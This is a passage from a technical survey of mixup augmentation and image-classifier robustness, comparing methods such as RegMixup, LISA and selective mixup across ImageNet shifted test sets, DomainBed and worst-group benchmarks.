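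A network can be made more robust to corruption without worsening its calibration on clean images. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues used a related measure of calibration error that gives more weight to large mismatches. Averaged over their four networks, the error on clean CIFAR-10 images was 5.7% for ERM, 13.9% for mixup and 3.6% for AugMix. On corrupted images, it was 23.0%, 11.4% and 8.5%, respectively. AugMix was better calibrated than ERM on both, and its classification error on corrupted images was about half of mixup's. AugMix keeps the full labels of its training images, so it doesn't train the network to be less confident on clear images.

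## Mixup on new collections and renditions of ImageNet classes

Mixup can make classifiers more accurate on new photographs of ImageNet classes, but the gain is no larger than their improved accuracy on ordinary test images would predict. On sketches, toys and other renditions, mixup seems to add a percentage point or two beyond the predicted gain. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one architecture, ResNet-50.

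### The test sets

Researchers mostly use five test sets to measure natural shift for ImageNet classifiers. The image counts come from *Prompting without Panic* (2025) and, for ObjectNet, from *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026).

- ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection procedure as closely as possible and has 10,000 new photographs of all 1,000 classes.
- ObjectNet has about 50,000 photographs of objects in unusual poses, from odd angles and against varied backgrounds, and 113 of its 313 classes overlap with ImageNet's.
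- ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of 200 classes, such as paintings, embroidery and toys.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs from 200 classes, all of which a ResNet-50 had misclassified.
- ImageNet-Sketch has about 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 classes.

Accuracy drops by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, but the collection procedure may account for much of this. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that correcting for statistical biases in the new set would reduce the drop to 3.6 points.

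### Effective robustness

A network that recognises objects better in general usually does better on a shifted test set too. To separate this effect from robustness, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet networks. For the 78 standard networks, which had no extra training data and no robustness method, they plotted accuracy on the shifted set against accuracy on the ordinary test set. On a logit scale the points lie close to a straight line, and for ImageNet-V2 the fit is almost perfect ($r^2 = 1.00$).

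The logit of an accuracy $a$ is $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The fitted line gives a predicted shifted accuracy $\beta(a)$, and effective robustness $\rho$ is the difference between the actual and the predicted accuracy:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(a) = m\,\text{logit}(a) + c, \qquad \rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

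Suppose that $m = 1$ and $c = \log 0.55$, so the shift multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.55. Network A is right on 75% of ordinary images. Its odds fall from 3 to 1.65, so the line predicts a shifted accuracy of 62.3%. Network B is right on 80%. Its odds fall from 4 to 2.2, so its predicted accuracy is 68.8%. If both networks score exactly as predicted, B is 6.5 points more accurate than A under shift, and its accuracy drops less (11.3 points against 12.7). B still has an effective robustness of zero, because the line predicts the same shifted accuracy for any network with 80% ordinary accuracy. A third network with 75% on ordinary images and 65% under shift would have an effective robustness of 2.7 points.

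Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data from adding a method to a given network. A useful method should improve both measures. Adversarial training shows why improving one is not enough. In the experiments of Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, it narrowed a ResNet-50's gap in error between ordinary images and renditions from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because error rose more on ordinary images (from 7.9% to 25.1%) than on renditions (from 63.9% to 68.6%).

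### Where mixup falls relative to the line

The comparison by Taori and colleagues includes one network trained with mixup, a ResNet-50. The table compares it with other ResNet-50 networks. The last column shows average accuracy over 38 synthetic corruptions.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 | Accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, four separate networks | 75.7% to 76.1% | −0.77 to +0.31 | 41.6% to 42.1% |
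| Mixup | 77.5% | −0.54 | 48.2% |
| Cutout | 77.1% | −0.65 | 43.8% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | −1.10 | 44.7% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | −0.53 | 50.8% |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | +0.73 | 53.9% |
| Extra Instagram images | 81.2% | +1.35 | 54.0% |

The mixup network is slightly below the line and within the range of the four ERM networks. Those four differ by more than a percentage point despite having the same architecture and training set, so one network isn't enough to detect a small effect. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone is about half a percentage point.

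Mixup is a real example of network B. The mixup network's ordinary accuracy is 1.3 points higher than that of the standard public ResNet-50, so the odds rule from the example predicts a gain of about 1.7 points on ImageNet-V2. Its effective robustness there is only 0.2 points above the ResNet-50's −0.77, but the same network gains 6.6 points under synthetic corruption. More generally, Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness to corruptions has a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 across networks with a robustness method or extra data.

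They list effective robustness network by network only for ImageNet-V2, but also give figures for selected networks on other test sets. For ObjectNet, they plotted every network and reported that the only ResNet-50 variants with consistent gains on both measures across the photographic test sets had trained on more data. This rules out a consistent benefit from mixup but doesn't give the size of its effect.

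Taori and colleagues also tested these networks against attacks at very small radii, running 100 steps of PGD at $\ell_\infty$ radii of 0.5/255 and 2/255 and at $\ell_2$ radii of 0.1 and 0.5. Averaged over the four attacks, accuracy is 22.0% for mixup and between 21.2% and 21.9% for the ERM networks. Even if the whole difference between mixup and the standard public ResNet-50 came from one attack, mixup would gain less than three points on that attack.

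### RegMixup

Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, kept the ordinary loss and added the mixup loss to it:

$$\ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \eta\,\ell(f(\tilde{x}_i), \tilde{y}_i)$$

Here $(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{y}_i)$ is a blend of the $i$-th example with another example from the batch. Results depended little on $\eta$, and the experiments used $\eta = 1$, which gives clean images and blends equal weight. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as ERM, compared with 1.2 times for mixup.

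The added term raises the mixing strength that works best. Tuning usually selects a small $\alpha$, around 0.2, for mixup alone, because strong blends look unlike test images. When clean images were always present, tuning selected an $\alpha$ of 10 or 20, which makes most blends close to equal averages.

Pinto and colleagues argue that mixup alone makes a network too uncertain about everything. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is 0.06 for a prediction of 99% cat and 1% dog and 0.61 for 70% cat and 30% dog. Because $\lambda$ is almost never exactly 0 or 1, a mixup network almost never trains on an unmixed image with its original label. It therefore learns to give high-entropy predictions for familiar images as well, so high entropy no longer indicates that an image is unfamiliar.

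The first step of this argument is weaker for small $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, about 42% of blends contain less than 1% of one of the two images, so the network trains on many nearly clean images with nearly full labels. At $\alpha = 1$, the share is 2%. This fits the calibration results on CIFAR-10, where mixup at $\alpha = 0.2$ was better calibrated than ERM on clean images and stronger mixing was much worse.

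High entropy also does not by itself prevent a network from detecting unfamiliar images. If every image's entropy rose by the same amount, the unfamiliar images would still rank highest. Pinto and colleagues therefore tested the ranking by measuring the probability that a random unfamiliar image has higher entropy than a random familiar one, which is 50% for a network that guesses.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | ERM | Mixup | RegMixup |
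|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.0% | 87.5% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.6% | 83.2% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 86.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.1% |

The CIFAR-10 networks, all WideResNets, support the argument. Mixup makes detection worse in every case, while RegMixup makes it better than training with neither method. The ImageNet results are weak evidence either way, because none of the networks does much better than chance on ImageNet-O, a set of images from outside ImageNet's thousand classes.

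### Accuracy on the shifted sets

Pinto and colleagues also measured the accuracy of ResNet-50 on four of the five shifted sets, all but ObjectNet, and averaged the results over five training runs. The ensemble averages the predictions of five ERM networks.

| Test set | ERM | Mixup | RegMixup | AugMix | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.60% | 77.15% | 77.68% | 76.88% | 78.22% |
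| ImageNet-V2 | 64.53% | 64.58% | 65.66% | 64.94% | 66.68% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.41% | 39.05% | 39.76% | 38.29% | 38.94% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.72% | 26.34% | 26.98% | 25.61% | 27.03% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.76% | 3.29% | 5.96% | 2.63% | 2.11% |

Mixup is more accurate than ERM on every test set, but by only 0.05 points on ImageNet-V2. Pinto and colleagues did not compute effective robustness, but the ensemble allows a rough substitute because it raises ordinary accuracy without changing how any single network trains. The ensemble gains 1.62 points on ordinary images and 2.53 on ImageNet-R. Mixup gains 0.55 points on ordinary images, about a third as much, so its better ordinary accuracy should account for a gain of about 0.9 points on ImageNet-R. The next table gives the same estimate for three test sets.

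| Test set | Mixup, expected gain | Mixup, actual gain | RegMixup, expected gain | RegMixup, actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.13 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.9 | 2.64 | 1.7 | 3.35 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.8 | 1.62 | 1.5 | 2.26 |

Mixup and RegMixup both gain less than expected on ImageNet-V2, which is consistent with mixup falling slightly below the line of Taori and colleagues. Both gain more than expected on renditions, by about 1.7 points, and on sketches, by about 0.8 points. The excess is nearly the same for the two methods, so RegMixup's lead over mixup on these two sets probably reflects its better ordinary accuracy. The estimate of the expected gain assumes that ensembles behave like other accurate networks, which may not be exactly true.

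ImageNet-A needs separate treatment because its creators used a ResNet-50 to select the images. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it (0.5%), while more accurate ones improve rapidly. RegMixup more than doubles ERM's accuracy, classifying about 240 more of the 7,500 images correctly. The ensemble has the best ordinary accuracy but does worse than a single ERM network, possibly because its five ERM-trained ResNet-50 networks share the weaknesses of the ResNet-50 used for selection, whereas a network trained differently makes different mistakes. RegMixup's gain may therefore partly reflect how much it differs from that ResNet-50, just as mixup's resistance to transferred attacks may partly reflect its difference from the source network.

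Pinto and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two newly collected test sets for CIFAR-10. With a WideResNet, mixup makes 23% fewer errors than ERM on the ordinary test set, but only 6% fewer on CIFAR-10.1 and 12% fewer on CIFAR-10.2. For RegMixup, the reductions are 34%, 22% and 21%. AugMix is much more accurate than both methods on synthetic corruptions (90.0%, against 83.1% for RegMixup), but less accurate than RegMixup on both new test sets. Pinto and colleagues suspect that AugMix's operations resemble the synthetic corruptions, though they are not identical.

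### Dedicated augmentation

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues built ImageNet-R to test whether augmentation helps with natural shift, and introduced a method called DeepAugment. It passes each training image through a network that outputs another image, such as one designed for compression, while distorting that network's weights and internal signals, for instance by setting some to zero. The resulting image shows the same object with strange textures and colours. The classifier trains on the distorted and clean images together.

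They did not test mixup. For a ResNet-50, they report these error rates on ImageNet-R:

| Training | Error on ordinary images, same 200 classes | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |

DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the error by 10.7 points. In the experiments of Pinto and colleagues, mixup lowers it by 2.6 points, about a quarter as much, from almost the same ERM baseline. But comparisons between the two papers are unreliable. AugMix lowers the error by 5.0 points in the DeepAugment experiments and by only 1.9 in those of Pinto and colleagues, where it does worse than mixup. Mixup and DeepAugment would have to be trained with the same code to measure the difference between them.

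Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues presented their results as clear evidence against the view that robustness methods cannot help with natural shift. They attribute this view to an early version of the work by Taori and colleagues. In a later version, Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and DeepAugment to their comparison and found that DeepAugment with AugMix gives a ResNet-50 an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, but that DeepAugment gives none on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet. So the two groups' measurements agree, and they disagree mostly about how far one can generalise from a single kind of shift.

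Mixup's effect also depends on the kind of shift. Among networks with a robustness method other than adversarial training, robustness to corruptions has a correlation of 0.76 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R, far higher than the overall figure for ImageNet-V2. Mixup helps moderately with corruptions, so it should help somewhat with renditions. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues argue that renditions change the textures ImageNet classifiers rely on heavily, and that varied augmentation helps by making texture less dependable during training. Mixup also disturbs texture, by laying one photograph over another, but nobody seems to have tested whether this explains its gain.

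Augmentation did little when the objects themselves changed. In another of their tests, classifiers trained to recognise types of business from North American shopfronts were tested on French ones. The error with ERM rose from 27.2% to 56.7%. On the French shopfronts, the error was 55.4% with AugMix and 59.1% with DeepAugment. Mixup was again not tested.

### Large-scale pretraining

Training on far more images can lower error much more than any augmentation. A ResNeXt-101, a larger convolutional network, has an error of 57.5% on ImageNet-R when it trains on ImageNet alone, and 24.2% when it first trains on about a billion Instagram images. But Instagram contains many artistic renditions, so ImageNet-R may hardly be a distribution shift for that network. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images as ImageNet, lowered a ResNet-50's error by only 1.1 points.

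The number of training images does not seem to determine effective robustness. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell, but the networks stayed on the fitted line for ImageNet-V2. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.23. The highest effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, 2.1 points, came from a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes.

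CLIP models learn from images paired with text and can classify ImageNet images without training on ImageNet. *One Last Attention for Your Vision-Language Model* (2025) reports the accuracy of one CLIP model on four shifted sets, shown here beside that of the RegMixup ResNet-50.

| Network | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegMixup | 65.7% | 39.8% | 27.0% | 6.0% |
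| CLIP | 60.9% | 74.0% | 46.1% | 47.9% |

CLIP is less accurate than RegMixup on new photographs like those in ImageNet, but far more accurate on the other test sets. On renditions, CLIP is 34 points ahead of RegMixup, while RegMixup is only 3 points ahead of ERM. The comparison does not separate the effects of architecture, training method and data, but the gap is large enough to make mixup a minor factor in robustness to renditions.

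### Mixup when fine-tuning pretrained models

Most practitioners now start from a pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on images from their own task. This raises accuracy on the task but can lower it under shift, as *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) notes. A successful remedy for CLIP interpolates between the weights before and after fine-tuning:

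$$\theta_t = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}} + t\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

This blends two networks instead of two images, so it resembles mixup only in form. Mixout also acts on weights rather than images, randomly returning some of them to their pretrained values at each training step. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed pretrained values with a running average of the weights. The paper fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. It reports consistent improvements over Mixout across all its benchmarks.

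Their analysis treats such methods as averages of $M$ related networks. The expected error under shift is approximately

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}$$

plus a term that grows with the distance between the networks' weights. Averaging many networks removes most of the variance, but the covariance remains, which is large when the networks make the same mistakes. Mixup could help if it made the averaged networks' mistakes less alike. Rebuffi and colleagues found something similar in adversarial training, where mixup improved robust accuracy only when they also averaged the weights.

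Controlled tests of mixup in fine-tuning appear to be rare or missing for these shifted sets, and results from networks trained from scratch may not apply to fine-tuned ones. The review of robust fine-tuning by Aminbeidokhti and colleagues covers weight averaging, ensembles and methods that update only a few weights, but not mixup. Mixup's soft labels might keep the weights closer to their pretrained values by pushing the network less strongly toward full confidence. But the blended images might damage pretrained features, because they look unlike the images used in pretraining.

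A fair test would fine-tune the same CLIP model with and without mixup, several times each, and then vary $t$ from 0 to 1. Plotting shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy at each $t$ would give a curve for each method. Mixup would improve robustness if its curve showed higher shifted accuracy at the same ordinary accuracy. Comparing the methods only at $t = 1$ could make a model look more robust when it is just less thoroughly fine-tuned.

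## Mixup across known domains and population groups

Many training sets record each example's source, such as a hospital or a year, or the group of people it concerns. Mixup can use these records to decide which examples to blend. Blending examples from randomly paired sources barely changes accuracy on an unseen source. Choosing pairs by both label and source can greatly improve accuracy for the groups where it is lowest. On the datasets with labelled groups, however, most of that gain comes from the more balanced sample of examples, which doesn't require blending.

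### Testing on an unseen domain

Domain generalisation means training a network on data from several sources, called domains, and testing it on a domain it has never seen. Earlier papers had used different networks, data and tuning, so *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common benchmark called DomainBed. It has seven image datasets, each with several domains. In PACS, for example, the domains are paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Two of the seven datasets are artificial and consist of handwritten digits whose colours or rotations differ between domains.

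DomainBed trains on all domains but one, measures accuracy on the held-out domain, and repeats this for each domain. Each method gets 20 random hyperparameter settings per held-out domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. On the five datasets of ordinary pictures, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for every method, using the same random crops, flips and colour changes.

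DomainBed's mixup blends examples from random pairs of domains, so it may combine a cartoon dog with a photographed guitar. The table compares it with ERM and three methods designed for data from several domains. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the network's internal features across domains. GroupDRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier works best in every domain.

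| Method | Settings chosen on the training domains | Settings chosen by leaving out one training domain | Settings chosen on the hidden domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| GroupDRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

Mixup's average is within 0.2 points of ERM's in every column, but the differences are larger on individual datasets. With settings chosen on the training domains, Mixup gains 1.7 points on wildlife photographs from different locations and 1.5 on pictures of household and office objects. It loses 1.4 on PACS and 1.6 on DomainNet, another dataset that mixes photographs with drawings. Mixup may therefore suit some domains better than others, but two gains and two losses are not enough to predict which.

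ERM's reported average varies between papers by more than mixup's lead over it. *SAND-mask* (2021), which uses the same benchmark, lists an average of 66.6% for ERM with settings chosen on the training domains, 0.4 points below the original figure.

### How the choice of settings affects the comparison

The three columns differ only in how the experimenters chose among the 20 settings. Normally, experimenters pick the settings that do best on held-out examples like the test examples, but in domain generalisation no such examples should be available.

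One way to choose a method's settings is to test them on examples held out from each training domain, which assumes that the hidden domain is similar to the training domains. Another is to leave out each training domain in turn, pick the settings with the best average accuracy on the omitted domains, and retrain on all the training domains. Choosing settings by their accuracy on the hidden domain is a form of cheating. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it only to show how much room for improvement exists, and they limit each method to 20 evaluations on that domain.

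If a paper compared mixup tuned on the hidden domain with an ERM network tuned on the training domains, mixup would appear 2.0 points better (69.0% against 67.0%), but 1.9 of those points would come from the difference in tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings.

Accuracy on the coloured digits depends the most on how the settings are chosen. ERM reaches 52.0% with settings chosen on the training domains, 34.2% with settings chosen by leaving out one training domain, and 58.5% with settings chosen on the hidden domain. This dataset accounts for about four fifths of the drop in ERM's average between the first two columns. IRM reaches 70.2% on the coloured digits with settings chosen on the hidden domain, but only 51.8% with settings chosen on the training domains.

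### Pairing examples by label and domain

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, argued that mixup needs to choose its pairs more carefully. Their method, LISA, has two pairing rules:

- The same-label rule blends examples with the same label from different domains.
- The same-domain rule blends examples from the same domain with different labels.

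For each batch of examples, LISA picks one of the rules at random, with a probability that the experimenter tunes.

The rules target spurious correlations, which are associations between the label and an irrelevant feature that may not hold after training. For example, a set of 100 pictures might have 45 of cows on grass, 5 of cows on sand, 5 of camels on grass and 45 of camels on sand. A classifier that uses only the ground to identify the animal is right on 90% of them. If cow and grass are coded as +1 and camel and sand as −1, the correlation between animal and ground is 0.8.

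Ordinary mixup leaves this correlation at exactly 0.8. Blending independent random pairs multiplies the covariance of animal and ground, and both of their variances, by the average of $\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2$, so the factor cancels out of the correlation. The ground therefore remains as useful to a network for predicting the animal as it was before blending.

The same-label rule pairs every cow on grass with a cow on sand. At $\lambda = 0.7$ the ground is 70% grass and 30% sand, but the label is still entirely "cow". Camel blends contain the same range of grass and sand, so the ground no longer helps predict the label. The same-domain rule pairs a cow on grass with a camel on grass, so the ground stays the same while the label changes with $\lambda$. The average label is half cow and half camel on both grass and sand, so this rule also reduces the correlation between ground and label to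 zero.

Yao and colleagues proved a related result for linear classifiers on data with two labels and two domains, where each of the four combinations follows a Gaussian distribution. If the spurious correlation is strong enough and some further conditions hold, then with enough data LISA has lower worst-group error than both ERM and ordinary mixup. The theorem doesn't compare LISA with simply balancing the groups.

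### LISA on WILDS and on labelled groups

WILDS is a collection of datasets whose shifts arise from how people gathered the data. Yao and colleagues used four of its datasets to test LISA on new domains. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from five hospitals, FMoW has satellite images from different years and regions, RxRx1 has cell images from 51 experimental batches, and Amazon has product reviews by 7,676 people. Yao and colleagues also used MetaShift, in which a classifier must tell cats from dogs against new backgrounds. Each comparison used the same blending method for LISA and for random pairs, so "mixup" in these experiments sometimes means CutMix or Manifold Mixup.

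| Dataset and measure | ERM | Mixup, random pairs | Best of seven other methods | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, average accuracy | 70.3% | 71.2% | 74.7% | 77.1% |
| FMoW, accuracy in the worst region | 32.8% | 34.2% | 34.6% | 35.5% |
| RxRx1, average accuracy | 29.9% | 26.5% | 30.8% | 31.9% |
| Amazon, accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 53.8% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
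| MetaShift, worst-group accuracy | 52.1% | 51.3% | 52.3% | 54.2% |

Mixup with random pairs beats ERM on two datasets and does worse on three, while LISA has the best result on all five. LISA's largest gain over ERM, 6.8 points on Camelyon17, is about as large as the typical variation between training runs on that dataset, but each figure is an average over ten runs.

LISA's advantage over ERM on MetaShift grew as the test backgrounds became less like the training ones. Its accuracy was 81.3%, compared with 80.1% for ERM, at the smallest distance between the two, and 37.5%, compared with 33.2%, at the largest.

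Yao and colleagues used only one of LISA's two rules, the same-label rule, on all five datasets. On Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1, they blended any two examples with the same label, regardless of domain. They suggest that labels and domains are only weakly correlated in those three datasets, so restricting the pairs by domain brings little benefit.

The gains are much larger on datasets where the domains are known during training but some combinations of label and domain are rare. For worst-group accuracy, each combination counts as a group. Coloured MNIST associates digits with colours, Waterbirds places cut-out birds on land or water backgrounds, and CelebA contains celebrity faces in which hair colour is associated with gender. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, grouped by the demographic identities they mention. Upweighting multiplies the loss on rare groups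 so that they count for more.

| Worst-group accuracy | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
| Mixup | 3.1% | 56.2% | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| Upweighting | 66.0% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| Mixup + upweighting | 71.8% | 85.6% | 88.0% | 66.1% |
| GroupDRO | 68.6% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 70.0% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

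Of the methods in the table, LISA performs best on three of the four datasets. But upweighting, which doesn't blend examples, achieves 80% to 95% of LISA's gain over ERM. Mixup alone helps little on the first three datasets, as the cow example would suggest, since mixup leaves the correlation there unchanged.

Yao and colleagues concluded that LISA works by cancelling spurious correlations, because it beat mixup with random pairs even after they added upweighting to mixup. They also tried to predict an example's domain from the network's raw class scores. On Coloured MNIST they were right 58% of the time for LISA, 83% for ERM and 92% for mixup, so LISA's outputs depended less on the domain. But neither result separates the effect of blending examples from the effect of choosing which ones to blend.

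### How choosing pairs resamples the data

Choosing pairs by a rule changes how often the network trains on each example. In the cow example, the same-label rule always pairs a picture with grass and a picture with sand, so each rare combination makes up 25% of the selected pictures, compared with 5% of the dataset. Training on the selected pictures without blending them would also reduce the correlation to zero.

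Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad pointed out and measured this side effect in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (2023). The next table gives the calculated effect for Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Each entry is a group's share of the images fed to the network, whether blended or not.

| Group | In the dataset | Same label, different background | Same background, different label |
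|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 38.4% | 37.1% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 38.4% | 12.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 11.6% | 37.1% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 11.6% | 12.9% |

Under the same-domain rule, waterbirds on land appear about 30 times as often as they do in the dataset. Both rules remove the association between bird and background, but only the same-domain rule makes the two kinds of bird equally common.

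With two classes, pairing only examples from different classes produces an equal number from each. Teney and colleagues proved that with more classes, this pairing leaves the class distribution at least as even as before, measured by entropy. For instance, if three classes make up 70%, 20% and 10% of a dataset, pairing each example with a random one from another class changes the proportions to about 48%, 34% and 18%.

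To separate resampling from blending, Teney and colleagues selected pairs by the same rules but put both examples into the batch unblended, then dropped half the batch at random to keep its size the same. This control can differ from ERM only through resampling, and from selective mixup only through blending. They trained each method nine times on each of five datasets where selective mixup had previously shown gains.

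Resampling accounted for the whole gain from selective mixup on two datasets. On Waterbirds, the best form of selective mixup did no better than sampling the four groups equally, even though the rare groups contain few distinct images and blending might have helped by adding variety. Ordinary mixup did worse than ERM on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, the best pairing rule worked better without blending.

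Blending made its own contribution on the other three:

- On hospital records, where the task is to predict whether a patient will be readmitted, ordinary mixup helped slightly and so did balancing the classes. Selective mixup performed about as well as the two effects combined.
- On titles of research preprints in 172 subject categories, blending raised accuracy by a roughly constant amount whatever the sampling. Sampling all the categories equally did great harm, because the test set was closer to the original proportions than to equal ones.
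- On yearbook portraits from different periods, blending only portraits with the same label clearly beat ERM. This rule does not resample anything, so the gain must come from blending. Combining it with equal sampling of the two classes gave the best result of all.

Resampling only helps if it brings the training data closer to the test data. In all five datasets, the test set or its scoring weights the classes or groups more equally than the training set does. In the hospital records, the larger class makes up 78.2% of the training data but 66.5% of the test data. Sampling the classes equally and then adding a random partner for each example lowers the larger class's share to 64.3%, close to the test figure.

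Teney and colleagues therefore predicted that selective mixup would fail if the test data were less balanced than the training data. When they swapped the training and test sets of yearbook portraits, the methods that had previously helped did harm. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that selective mixup is a serious risk for anyone who cannot predict how the data will change after training.

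Resampling doesn't explain all of LISA's results. On Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1, LISA blends any two examples with the same label, which leaves the proportions of labels and domains unchanged. The gains there cannot come from resampling and may come from blending within a class. These blends keep their full label, unlike most blends in ordinary mixup, so the gains support a different method from the one in the theorem.

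### Worst-group accuracy on twelve datasets

In the largest of these comparisons, *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They trained over 10,000 models, trying 16 random hyperparameter settings for each method and repeating the best one with three random seeds.

In the hardest test, the methods had no group labels for training or for choosing settings, so methods that normally balance groups had to balance classes instead. The table shows worst-group accuracy for three of the datasets and the average over all twelve. CheXpert consists of chest X-rays. Classifier retraining trains a whole network in the ordinary way, then retrains its final layer on balanced classes.

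| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 41.7% | 59.9% |
| Mixup | 77.5% | 57.8% | 37.4% | 60.0% |
| Reweighting | 71.9% | 69.6% | 73.7% | 63.6% |
| Resampling | 70.0% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 64.3% |
| GroupDRO | 73.1% | 68.3% | 74.7% | 64.5% |
| Classifier retraining | 76.3% | 69.6% | 74.6% | 66.1% |

Mixup scores 0.1 points higher than ERM, as it does on DomainBed. Resampling scores 4.4 points higher than ERM, but more than nine tenths of that gain comes from CheXpert and CelebA. Resampling can't help much either on datasets whose classes are already reasonably balanced.

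LISA's results in this test are identical to mixup's on every dataset, presumably because LISA reduces to ordinary mixup without domain labels. LISA's advantage depends on those labels.

Yang and colleagues also ran a test with group labels, choosing each method's settings by its worst-group accuracy on the test set, so these figures are best cases. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

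| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 66.8% |
| Mixup | 78.2% | 57.8% | 66.1% | 68.5% |
| Reweighting | 86.9% | 89.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Resampling | 77.7% | 87.4% | 73.3% | 72.3% |
| GroupDRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 70.6% | 76.0% |
| LISA | 88.7% | 86.5% | 73.7% | 73.3% |

LISA averages 80.6% over these four datasets, compared with 79.5% for reweighting and 67.7% for mixup. LISA therefore works well when group labels exist, but its lead over simple reweighting is small, and it has no lead on CelebA.

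Results for ordinary mixup on Waterbirds conflict. Yang and colleagues found that it raised worst-group accuracy by 8.4 points without group labels, whereas Yao and colleagues found a drop of 7.5 points and Teney and colleagues also found that it did harm. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, ERM's accuracy varied by almost five points between runs, which could explain some of the disagreement. Teney and colleagues noticed that published results varied considerably even for supposedly identical datasets and methods, and they compared methods only within their own code. A gain from mixup on Waterbirds alone is therefore weak evidence.

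The method for choosing settings matters even more here than on DomainBed. On six representative datasets, stopping training when overall accuracy peaked left worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the best reached in the same runs. Stopping when worst-class accuracy peaked reduced this gap to 1.8 points and required no group labels.

On CelebA, balancing the groups by reweighting with group labels raised worst-group accuracy by 27 points but lowered overall accuracy from 95.1% to 91.9%. It also lowered precision, the share of a class's predictions that are correct, from 76.4% to 63.2% in the class with the lowest precision. Mixup slightly improved overall accuracy and precision but did not improve worst-group accuracy.

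Better pretraining can raise worst-group accuracy without any group labels. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on Waterbirds with ERM, and its worst-group accuracy was 69.9% after pretraining on ImageNet-21K and 82.7% after pretraining on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs.

### When the link between source and label changes

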